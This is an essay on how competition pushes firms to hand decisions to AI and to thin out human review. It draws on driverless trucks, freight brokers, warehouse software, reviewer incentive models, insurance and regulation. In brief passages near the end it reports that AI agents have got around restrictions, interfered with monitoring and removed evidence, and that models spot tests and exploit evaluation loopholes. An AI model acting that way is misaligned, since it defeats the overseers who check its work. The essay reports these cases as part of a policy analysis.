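If Aurora's trucks had no fatal crash in their 440,000 miles, the 95% upper limit on their fatal crash rate is 3/440,000, or about 680 per 100 million miles. The rate for trucks with human drivers is roughly 1.8, so the record is compatible with Aurora's trucks being almost 400 times as deadly. Human drivers would also have a better than 99% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash.

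To bring the limit down to 1.8, a fleet would need to drive about 167 million miles without a fatal crash. That would take 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, just over four years. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of getting that far without a fatal crash, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did similar calculations for cars in *Driving to safety*. They found that proving reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

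Minor crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop took RAND's figures to mean that about a million miles would be enough to assess the rate of crashes of all kinds. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the human drivers in the comparison must face the same range of conditions as the self-driving vehicles. A self-driving truck that runs only on southern highways should therefore be compared with human drivers on those highways, not with the national average.

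The crash counts must also be comparable. By April 2026, Aurora had reported 370,000 driverless miles with no collisions "attributed" to its system. That count excludes any collisions Aurora blames on someone else, whereas ordinary crash statistics usually include every crash, regardless of fault.

Developers have other evidence, such as simulations and tests of individual parts. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to the same mailing list, argues that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a truck is 100 times as deadly as a human driver and a 90% chance that it is equally safe. After 440,000 miles without a fatal crash, the 10% should fall to about 5%. An engineer who started at 50% should still be at 31%, and the miles alone can't show which starting estimate was right.

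This makes waiting less valuable, because a trucking company that holds back for a year will learn almost nothing about fatal crashes from a rival's clean record.

### When an AI agent misquotes a load

Freight brokers can tolerate far more errors. A broker finds a trucking company to carry a customer's goods and keeps the difference between what the customer pays and what the trucker charges. Customers often email several brokers for a price, and a broker who replies slowly may lose the load to another.

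C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker, uses AI agents to answer emailed requests for truckload quotes. Executives said in 2025 that staff had previously answered only 60% to 65% of these requests, typically in 17 to 20 minutes. The agents answered all of them, taking about 32 seconds each.

Suppose a freight broker's employee takes 15 minutes over a quote, at a cost of $10, and never makes a mistake. An AI agent costs almost nothing, but sometimes quotes $200 too little, and every customer who gets such a quote accepts it. The agent is cheaper as long as it makes this mistake in fewer than one quote in 20. The broker pays for the mistake itself and finds out quickly, because no trucker will take the load at the expected price. The broker therefore has little reason to wait for a better agent, whatever its rivals do.

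Booking the truck is riskier than quoting the price. Criminals pose as trucking companies to steal cargo, and CargoNet, which tracks these thefts, put the average loss in 2024 at about $200,000. At that cost, one theft in every 20,000 bookings would cancel out a saving of $10 per booking. An agent might also hire a trucking company with a poor safety record, which puts other road users at risk, and US courts have disagreed about whether the broker is liable. A broker could sensibly let an agent send quotes but have a person approve any trucking company the broker hasn't used before.

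Rivalry probably matters more among freight brokers than in driverless trucking, because a broker can lose a load within minutes. But C.H. Robinson's figures only show how much faster the company became. They don't measure how much business slower brokers lost. The company was also describing its own success to investors and customers.

### When software sets the pace of work

In many warehouses, software measures how fast each person works and flags those who fall behind. In 2019, *The Verge* published a document in which a lawyer for Amazon said its system automatically generated warnings and dismissals over productivity, without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override the system. If they rarely did, Amazon had in effect handed some of its firing decisions to the software.

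Washington State's safety inspectors examined 12 tasks at an Amazon warehouse in Kent and found that ten created a serious risk of back, shoulder, wrist or knee injuries. In 2022, they fined the company $60,000 for a "willful" violation and blamed the pace of work. Amazon appealed, and in 2024 a judge at the state's appeals board overturned the citations.

Bernie Sanders's majority staff on a US Senate committee published a report in December 2024, based partly on Amazon's own documents. It found that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon is large enough to raise that average, so the gap with other companies' warehouses was wider. An internal Amazon study had linked back injuries to the number of items a worker picked and suggested a limit of 1,940 repeated movements in a ten-hour shift. According to the report, concern about productivity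 led Amazon to reject changes that might have reduced injuries. Amazon called the report misleading, said it relied on outdated documents, and denied having fixed quotas.

Fast work may not be the only cause of the injuries, and automation can prevent some of them. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that severe injuries were about 40% lower in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without, but less severe injuries were 77% higher. Robots spare people long walks and heavy lifting, but the people who remain may have to repeat the same movements faster.

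The software may measure work perfectly and still set a pace that hurts people, so making it more accurate would not prevent these injuries. Workers' compensation insurance pays for treatment and part of the lost wages, but not for years of back pain.

### Delivery times in China

The clearest evidence of rivals pushing each other comes from meal delivery. In 2020, the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described how Meituan and Ele.me, the two largest delivery apps, used software to plan riders' routes and set their deadlines. Between 2016 and 2019, the industry's average delivery time fell by ten minutes. Riders told the magazine that they ran red lights to avoid fines for late deliveries, and that the software sometimes routed them against traffic. In the first half of 2017, Shanghai's police recorded an average of one delivery rider killed or injured every two and a half days.

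When riders broke traffic laws to arrive on time, the software used their faster trips to set shorter deadlines. Each rider had to keep up with the others, and each app with its rival, as in Red Queen competition.

Within days of the outcry over the article, Ele.me let customers agree to wait five or ten minutes longer, and Meituan gave riders eight more minutes. Either app could presumably have done this sooner, but it would have looked slow beside its rival. The public was angry at both apps at once, which made it safer for each to slow down.

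### What separates these cases

| Decision | Cost of being late | When errors show | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a truck | Small so far for trucking companies | A crash shows immediately, but the crash rate takes years | Other road users |
| Quoting a load | Possibly large, since customers choose within minutes | Within days | The broker |
| Setting the pace in a warehouse | Higher labor costs every year | After months or years of strain | Workers |
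| Setting delivery deadlines | Customers can switch apps for the next meal | After crashes, which the public may not connect to the app | Riders and other road users |

Meal delivery is the only case in which the documents describe two rivals shortening the same deadline in step. Former TuSimple employees described a rush, but pressure from investors may have contributed as much as competition with other developers. It is plausible that freight brokers face competitive pressure, but nobody has published a good measure of it.

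According to Senate staff, Amazon's documents show managers weighing injuries against productivity, not against losing customers to a particular rival. Amazon is also very profitable, so it could afford slower warehouses more easily than most of its competitors. This fits an externality better than adoption forced by competition, because Amazon bears only part of the cost of its workers' injuries.

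## Whether safety margins and human review survive the pressure

According to the Senate staff's report, Amazon's managers considered changes that might have reduced injuries and rejected them. A firm can also lose a safety margin without anyone deciding to give it up, when many people each make a small saving that looks harmless.

### How a safety margin disappears

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place inside three boundaries. The firm loses so much money that it fails if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can handle if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers avoid the first boundary by cutting costs, and workers avoid the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both bring the firm closer to the third. Managers can see losses in the accounts and workers know when they are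 overloaded, but often nobody knows where the third boundary is until someone crosses it.

Backup safeguards make that boundary harder to see, because a firm can lose one and notice no difference. Suppose an AI system makes ten serious errors a year, and three separate checks each catch 90% of the errors that reach them. On average, one error gets past all three every 100 years. If one department drops its check to save money, an error gets through every ten years on average, but there is still a 61% chance that none will in the next five. A second department may then drop its check, believing two others remain, which would let an error through about once a year.

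Rasmussen saw this pattern in the case of a ferry that left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open in 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. People in different parts of the business had each tried to save time or money in their own area, and none could see how their decisions combined. In his view, preventing the last mistake before such an accident only postpones it, because another mistake will set it off later.

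Rasmussen drew on accident records, so he couldn't tell how many firms drift toward the boundary and stop in time. He also blamed competition for a group of disasters including Chernobyl, but the Soviet state owned that power station, and it had no competitors. A tight budget or an official target can evidently reduce a safety margin too.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people got used to warning signs before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. The design allowed for no damage to these seals, but engineers had found some after a flight in 1981. They studied it, judged the risk acceptable and let the shuttle fly again. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment, and damage that had once alarmed them came to seem normal.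 Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so an inspector looking for broken rules might have found little wrong. A firm could get used to an AI system's odd mistakes in the same way, as long as each one turned out to be harmless.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practice working near it. For a firm that uses AI, this might mean measuring how many errors each check catches, so that a department knows how many more it would miss without that check.

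### Uber's test car

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber had removed or weakened several safeguards, each for a reason that sounded sensible.

| Safeguard | What Uber did before the crash | Reason | What Uber did afterward |
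|---|---|---|---|
| A second person in the car | Stopped using one in September and October 2017 | A new tablet had simplified the work, and Uber could test more cars | Brought the second person back |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes couldn't rank conflicting commands | Changed the radar frequency and left the braking on |
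| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed it by one second, and didn't use it just to soften a crash | False alarms could make the car brake hard for nothing | Removed the delay and let the car brake to soften a crash |

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the deliberate delay used up most of the remaining time. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own braking system, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, the system avoided 17 of the crashes and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

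These changes left the driver as the main safeguard. The driver was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber banned phones and had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it knew attention was a problem. But it rarely reviewed video from inside its cars, and investigators found no sign that it had ever checked this driver's. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which probably made it harder to stay alert.

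Uber wanted to test more cars, which fits a race to develop the technology first. But Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a rival, kept two people in each car, a safeguard Uber had dropped. Uber also solved the radar and braking problems within nine months of the crash, which suggests that Volvo's system had been off mainly because nobody had made it a priority. The new tests were limited to 25 miles an hour, though, so they don't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily at higher speeds.

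### Do less profitable airlines have more accidents?

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose tested whether financial pressure makes airline accidents more likely, using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits went on to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines.

This supports Shleifer's view that firms with profits to spare can resist competitive pressure longest. Poor management could cause both low profits and accidents, however, so it is not proof. Competition between airlines grew after deregulation in 1978, yet accident rates across the industry continued to fall as aircraft and training improved. Strong competition can therefore put some firms under dangerous financial pressure while the industry as a whole gets safer.

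Airlines also had to meet federal safety standards, which limited how much a struggling airline could cut. Few such standards exist for how carefully a firm's staff must review an AI system's decisions.

### Why better AI makes review harder to pay for

The fewer errors an AI system makes, the more a firm may have to pay people to keep looking for them. Suppose that a firm pays someone to review an AI system's work, one item at a time. Four quantities matter:

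- *p* is the AI's error rate per item. (In the adoption condition, it was the chance of a serious error in a year.)
- *c* is what it costs the reviewer, in time and effort, to check an item.
- *q* is the chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong item finds the error and fixes it.
- *B* is the reviewer's bonus for each item that turns out to be right.

The firm can see whether the final result is right, but not whether the reviewer really checked it. A reviewer who approves everything unread gets the bonus whenever the AI was right, which is worth *B*(1 − *p*) on average. One who checks also gets it after fixing an error, which is worth *B*(1 − *p* + *pq*) − *c*. Checking is therefore worth the effort only if *Bpq* is at least *c*, or

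*B* ≥ *c*/(*pq*).

If checking costs $1 and finds 80% of errors, the numbers are as follows.

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile | Errors caught in 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | 80 |
| 1% | $125 | 8 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the firm pays about $1.25 million in bonuses for 1,000 items and catches less than one error. The reviewer's effort costs $1,000, but almost all the bonus money goes to items the AI got right by itself. If each error did $100,000 in harm, checking would be well worth the cost of the effort but not the cost of the bonuses.

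Fining reviewers for missed errors would cost the firm less, because it would collect fines only when something went wrong. But the fine would also have to be $1,250 at an error rate of 0.1%, and it would rise tenfold each time errors became ten times rarer, until no worker could pay it. The threat of dismissal has a similar limit, since a reviewer can't lose more than the job is worth.

Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, their work suggests that a rational firm may limit or delay its use of the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The first and third options will be more expensive for a firm whose rivals already use the better AI, so competition favors dropping review.

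A firm that keeps human review but doesn't raise the reviewers' bonus can end up with more errors after buying a more accurate AI. Suppose it pays reviewers a bonus of $15 per correct item and its AI is wrong 10% of the time. The reviewers check, and errors remain in 2% of items. The firm then buys a system that is wrong only 5% of the time. The reviewers would now need a bonus of $25 to keep checking, so they stop, and errors remain in 5% of items.

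Misjudging the AI can have the same effect. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models how people work with an AI system as it improves. In the model, people who judge the system accurately do better work with it as it improves, but those who overrate it may cut their effort so much that the joint result gets worse.

In some experiments, people working with AI became less careful. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a summary of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters judge the math ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people tried less hard when the AI was confident. But in that experiment, the best policy was to let the AI decide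 those cases alone and send the uncertain ones to people. Less human review therefore doesn't always make decisions worse, provided that the AI's confidence is a good guide to when it is wrong.

### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

A more complicated bonus does not solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on how accurate the results are, the pay needed to keep reviewers working grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. This also holds if the firm checks a random sample of results or pays reviewers for agreeing with each other.

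Yin and colleagues propose planting errors on purpose and paying a bonus to reviewers who catch them. If the firm in the example plants an error in 5% of items, a reviewer who checks has a 4% chance (5% × 80%) of earning the bonus on each item, so a $25 bonus covers the $1 of effort. The firm then pays an average of $1 per item, however rare the AI's own errors become. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans to keep screeners alert.

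The method works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. A firm can reuse mistakes its AI has made before, but reviewers who get good at spotting those may still miss a new kind. Planting errors also takes work, and the firm has to make sure none reaches a customer. A firm that bears little of the harm from errors has little reason to do this work.

These models also assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort. Many doctors and engineers check carefully because they care about the result, so a firm may get more review than it pays for. If the firm relies on this extra care while giving each person more to check, it may not notice when reviewers stop providing it.

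### Limits of time, attention and skill

Even a well-paid reviewer has limited time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, shows that if the work of reviewing grows by a fixed percentage each year while a firm hires the same number of reviewers each year, the work eventually exceeds what they can handle. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once offsets only about 2.6 years of growth. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion and that, with less time, they search less, approve more applications and grant patents that are less likely to be valid.

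Naito's argument is about institutions such as courts and patent offices, which can't control how much people send them. A firm, however, can slow its own AI system until its reviewers catch up. But if its rivals don't do the same, it has to accept the disadvantage of being late.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Users who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passed its tests. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem, which she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is less prepared when it fails.

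Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognize fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. All of this takes paid time, and a firm that stopped doing it would probably see no difference for a while. They argue for better oversight but do not test it, and much of the evidence they cite comes from older kinds of automation.

### A company that doubled its output

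The best evidence against a rapid loss of quality comes from a software company whose technology chief ordered its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The order, issued in June 2025, set a target for the number of code changes per developer. The company reached it in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of the changes.

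| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share of changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Even so, the share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

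We would expect this if people had been reviewing more than they needed to, or if the AI reviewers were catching what people now missed. Another possibility is that many errors had not yet been found. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and they may fix a fault without reverting anything. Counting reversions therefore misses undiscovered security holes, some failures that customers suffer, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they could not rule out these problems.

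The share of changes that were reverted held steady, but reversions per developer rose by about 40% because developers were making so many more changes. If each bad change does the same harm, total harm went up even though the average change was no worse.

AI-written changes were about as likely to get human review as comparable changes by the same developer in the same month. This suggests that reviewers were short of time, not that they had decided to trust AI. Late in the study, the company also began delegating approval of some changes to AI. Utah's acne pilot reduces human review in planned stages, whereas much of the decline in review at this company came from the volume of work.

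The order came from inside the company, and the study doesn't establish whether competition influenced it. The company also had an unusually large AI budget and could usually undo a mistake. A hospital or trucking company that cut human review by the same amount would be taking a different risk.

### When AI developers delegate their own research

Companies that build AI have more reason than most to fear being late, and some of them have shortened their safety work. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the matter blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. These explanations could both be true, and a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. But some dangerous abilities take a long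 time to find, and one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's were discovered only two months into testing.

Some developers' safety policies allow them to change their requirements in response to what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic included a similar clause in its October 2024 policy, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

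These clauses come close to describing forced adoption, since each company would keep a safeguard as long as its rivals kept theirs. The reasoning also resembles Tan's model, in which a developer faces a disaster whether or not it holds back. If several developers have such clauses and one drops a safeguard, the clauses could allow all the others to drop theirs.

Developers also delegate parts of their own research to AI. A researcher loses little by handing over a task the AI often fails at, as long as the failure is obvious, but a wrong result that looks finished does more damage.

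As long as agents fail often, their users have good reason to check the results. If the contracting paradox applies here, human review will be harder to sustain when failures are rare.

Some evidence suggests that people already review less where AI does more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted. But among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Developers keep their most important code private, so their internal review could be stricter or looser than their review of public code.

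Errors in this work can also weaken the safeguards. Developers have disclosed cases where their agents got around restrictions or interfered with monitoring, and such an agent may remove the evidence a reviewer would need to catch it.

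## Which rules would remove the pressure

A firm can't escape the trap by being careful on its own, but a law can change its incentives. A firm delegates when *bpH* is less than *s* + *d*. Liability raises *b*, the share of the harm *H* that the firm bears. A standard that binds all rivals lowers *d*, the loss from being late, and a tax on delegation offsets part of *s*, the saving. Testing and incident reports help firms and customers find out *p*, the chance of a serious error.

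In the first two-firm example, each firm saves 2 million dollars a year by delegating and takes 3 million from a rival that waits. A serious error causes 400 million dollars in harm, so delegation is premature when *p* is above 0.5%.

### Making firms pay for the harm

If a law made the firms pay for all the harm instead of half, they would stop delegating at a *p* of 1.25% instead of 2.5%. At a *p* of 1%, both would still delegate, because each would expect to pay 4 million in damages but gain 5 million by saving on staff and not falling behind. Full liability covers the harm to outsiders, but a firm that waits would still lose customers.

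Courts could end the trap by awarding damages greater than the harm. If damages were 2.5 times the harm, a firm would delegate only when 1,000 × *p* was below 5, that is, when *p* was below 0.5%. The right multiple is (*s* + *d*)/*s*, so a court would have to know how much business the firm feared losing.

The main objection to relying on liability is bankruptcy. A firm worth 50 million can pay only an eighth of the 400 million harm, so its owners would delegate until *p* reached 10%, however much they legally owed. Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the firm had to insure the full 400 million and its insurer knew that *p* was 1%, the premium would be about 4 million a year, and the firm would again face the full cost. But it would still be in the trap, because the premium is less than the 5 million it gains by delegating. An insurer that can't tell reliable systems from unreliable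 ones also has to charge the same for both, so firms wouldn't get a lower premium for taking care.

Liability and insurance also work only for harm that someone traces to the firm. If victims trace half of the harm, the firm bears at most half of its cost, unless courts double the damages in the cases they see.

### How insurers have treated AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they may have covered the harm it caused, as the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin explained to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. If premiums didn't depend on AI use either, a firm that delegated decisions to AI paid no more for insurance than one that kept its staff.

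Insurers began to withdraw this cover in 2025. In November, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

In January 2026, insurers gained access to standard wording that removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that five large insurers, including Chubb and Travelers, had filed to use it or similar wording by April. A review of state filings found 2,369 such exclusions in force by mid-year, but this is a count of filing records and doesn't show how many firms have lost cover.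 McMullin thought that might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer replaced the lost cover.

These exclusions make large, solvent firms pay for their AI's errors themselves, which gives them more reason to be careful. A small firm that can't pay still goes bankrupt, but its victims no longer have an insurer to claim from. To make liability work for small firms, lawmakers may have to require cover that insurers are now reluctant to sell.

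Some insurers may charge for the risk instead. McMullin pointed out that broad exclusions make a policy less attractive to customers, almost all of whom use AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warning that such exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". In 2025, the company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy gives the insurer a reason to measure reliability, but the insurer can't price errors too rare to show up in the assessment.

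### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments.

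The case will test whether a court holds a developer responsible for harm that it could foresee but didn't intend. Even if California wins, OpenAI may not have to pay for the harm. The state is suing under its nuisance and unfair-competition laws, which lead to court orders and penalties instead of damages. The penalty for unfair competition is at most $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled.

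California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That would affect the other side of the adoption condition, since a firm gains little by adopting early if it later has to hand over what it earned.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The reply points to a weakness of lawsuits as a remedy, though it doesn't answer the allegations. A court order binds only the defendant, so if OpenAI had to slow its testing while its rivals did not, it would lose more by being late.

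Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users and others, is closer to ordinary liability. It seeks damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that its claims include negligence (failing to take reasonable care) and strict liability (which applies however careful the defendant was).

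When all the firms in an industry have dropped the same safeguard, one accused of negligence can argue that it was as careful as its rivals. US courts don't have to accept this argument. In 1932, an appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios.

### One standard for every rival

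Suppose a law bans delegation in the two-firm example until *p* is below 0.5%. When *p* is 1%, neither firm can delegate, so neither loses customers by waiting. The table compares this ban with liability, in millions of dollars a year.

| Rule | Firms delegate if *p* is below | Each firm's result at *p* = 1% | Outsiders' loss per firm at *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms pay for half the harm | 2.5% | 0 | 2 |
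| Firms pay for all the harm | 1.25% | −2 | 0 |
| Standard set at 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

At 1%, moving from half to full liability changes who loses the 2 million without changing what the firms do, while the standard prevents the loss.

The standard has to be enforceable. A firm that secretly broke it while its rival obeyed would gain 1 million if it had to pay for all the harm it caused, and 3 million if it had to pay for only half. If inspectors caught one offender in four, the fine needed to deter cheating would have to exceed 4 million under full liability and 12 million under half liability. A standard is therefore cheaper to enforce where firms also pay for the harm they do.

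Choosing the level is harder. A limit of 1% would allow systems with a *p* of 0.8%, and each firm would lose 1.2 million a year by using one. A limit of 0.1% would block systems with a *p* of 0.3%, which would have left each firm 0.8 million better off. A regulator can't easily measure *p* either. Showing that it is below 0.5% a year would take about 600 years of operation without a serious error, by the method used for Aurora's trucks. Most standards therefore require firms to follow certain steps, as the SEC does with brokers' order checks, instead of setting a maximum error rate, and a firm can follow every step and still have an unreliable system.

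### Agreements and mergers

Firms could also agree to wait. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that no such agreement would enforce itself, because each firm gains by breaking it whatever the others do. That result comes from a model in which firms choose only once. In the two-firm example, a firm that broke an agreement would gain 1 million in the first year, but would lose 2 million every year after that if its rival then delegated too. Two firms that can watch each other might therefore keep an agreement, but firms probably wouldn't if there were 20 of them or if outsiders couldn't see them delegate.

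Such agreements may also be illegal. US and EU law both prohibit competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and good intentions are not always a defense. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public, which resembles the argument for a pact on AI.

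Courts and regulators have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI firms could similarly use a safety agreement to avoid having to improve. A government can reduce the legal risk by setting the standard itself, and its standard would also bind firms that would never have signed an agreement.

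A merger goes further by removing the rival. The merged firm loses nothing by being late, so under full liability it delegates only when *p* is below 0.5%. Two models described earlier point in this direction. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a monopolist bears the whole loss of demand, and in the race model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms spend more of a fixed total on safety when there are fewer of them.

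A merger would also give the two firms more market power. At a *p* of 1%, ending the trap saves them 4 million a year between them, but if they fill 10 million orders a year, a price rise of 40 cents an order would cost their customers just as much. Nor does a merger address harm to outsiders. If the merged firm bore only half of that harm, it would delegate whenever *p* was below 1%. The English hospital reforms also suggest that less competition can make care worse when prices are fixed.

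### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is a broad attempt at a common standard. It applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and monitoring workers. These rules would cover warehouse software that flags slow workers, but share trading is not on the list.

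Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documents and automatic logs, allow for human oversight, and ensure accuracy and security, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* summarizes. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Firms that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so firms may still delegate decisions to AI.

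These duties don't apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed them by 16 months for listed uses, to December 2, 2027, and by 12 months for products, to August 2, 2028. The amendment also moved AI in machinery to separate rules, which must carry over the high-risk requirements.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were unfinished. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Competition was another reason, as governments can evidently fear falling behind just as firms do. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), quotes a Cypriot minister who called the amendment a step toward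 "a more competitive European Union".

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment mostly provided more time. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act is poorly suited to AI agents. Many agents don't count as high-risk, and an accuracy score is of little use for judging a system that carries out long tasks by itself. They also think the oversight rules don't suit systems designed to run with little human involvement. A freight broker's agent could fall outside the strictest rules even if it hired unsafe trucking companies.

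### Making errors visible

Rules could require testing before use, incident reports, or published error rates. If customers could see how often each firm's system failed, fewer would leave firms that waited to hand decisions to AI, so those firms would lose less by waiting. Victims could also trace harm more easily, so firms would bear a larger share of it.

Testing has become less reliable for the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release. Tests are still useful for finding common errors, as they were with Epic's sepsis alert.

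Incident reports are better for rare errors, because they combine many firms' experience. One firm would need 600 years without a serious error to show that *p* was below 0.5%, but 200 firms using the same system in similar conditions would need three years. Reports of near misses could reveal problems sooner. Since 1976, US pilots have sent such reports to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use them to punish the pilots.

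Publishing each firm's error rate could discourage firms from looking for errors, because a firm that looks hard will find more of them and may seem less reliable than a rival that doesn't look. A regulator could avoid this by keeping near-miss reports confidential and publishing only results from independent tests or audits.

### Taxing delegation

A government could also tax firms that delegate. In the two-firm example, a yearly tax of 3 million per delegating firm would cancel the cost of being late. Under full liability, the firms would then delegate only when *p* was below 0.5%. If they bore only half the harm, the tax would have to be 4 million to get the same result.

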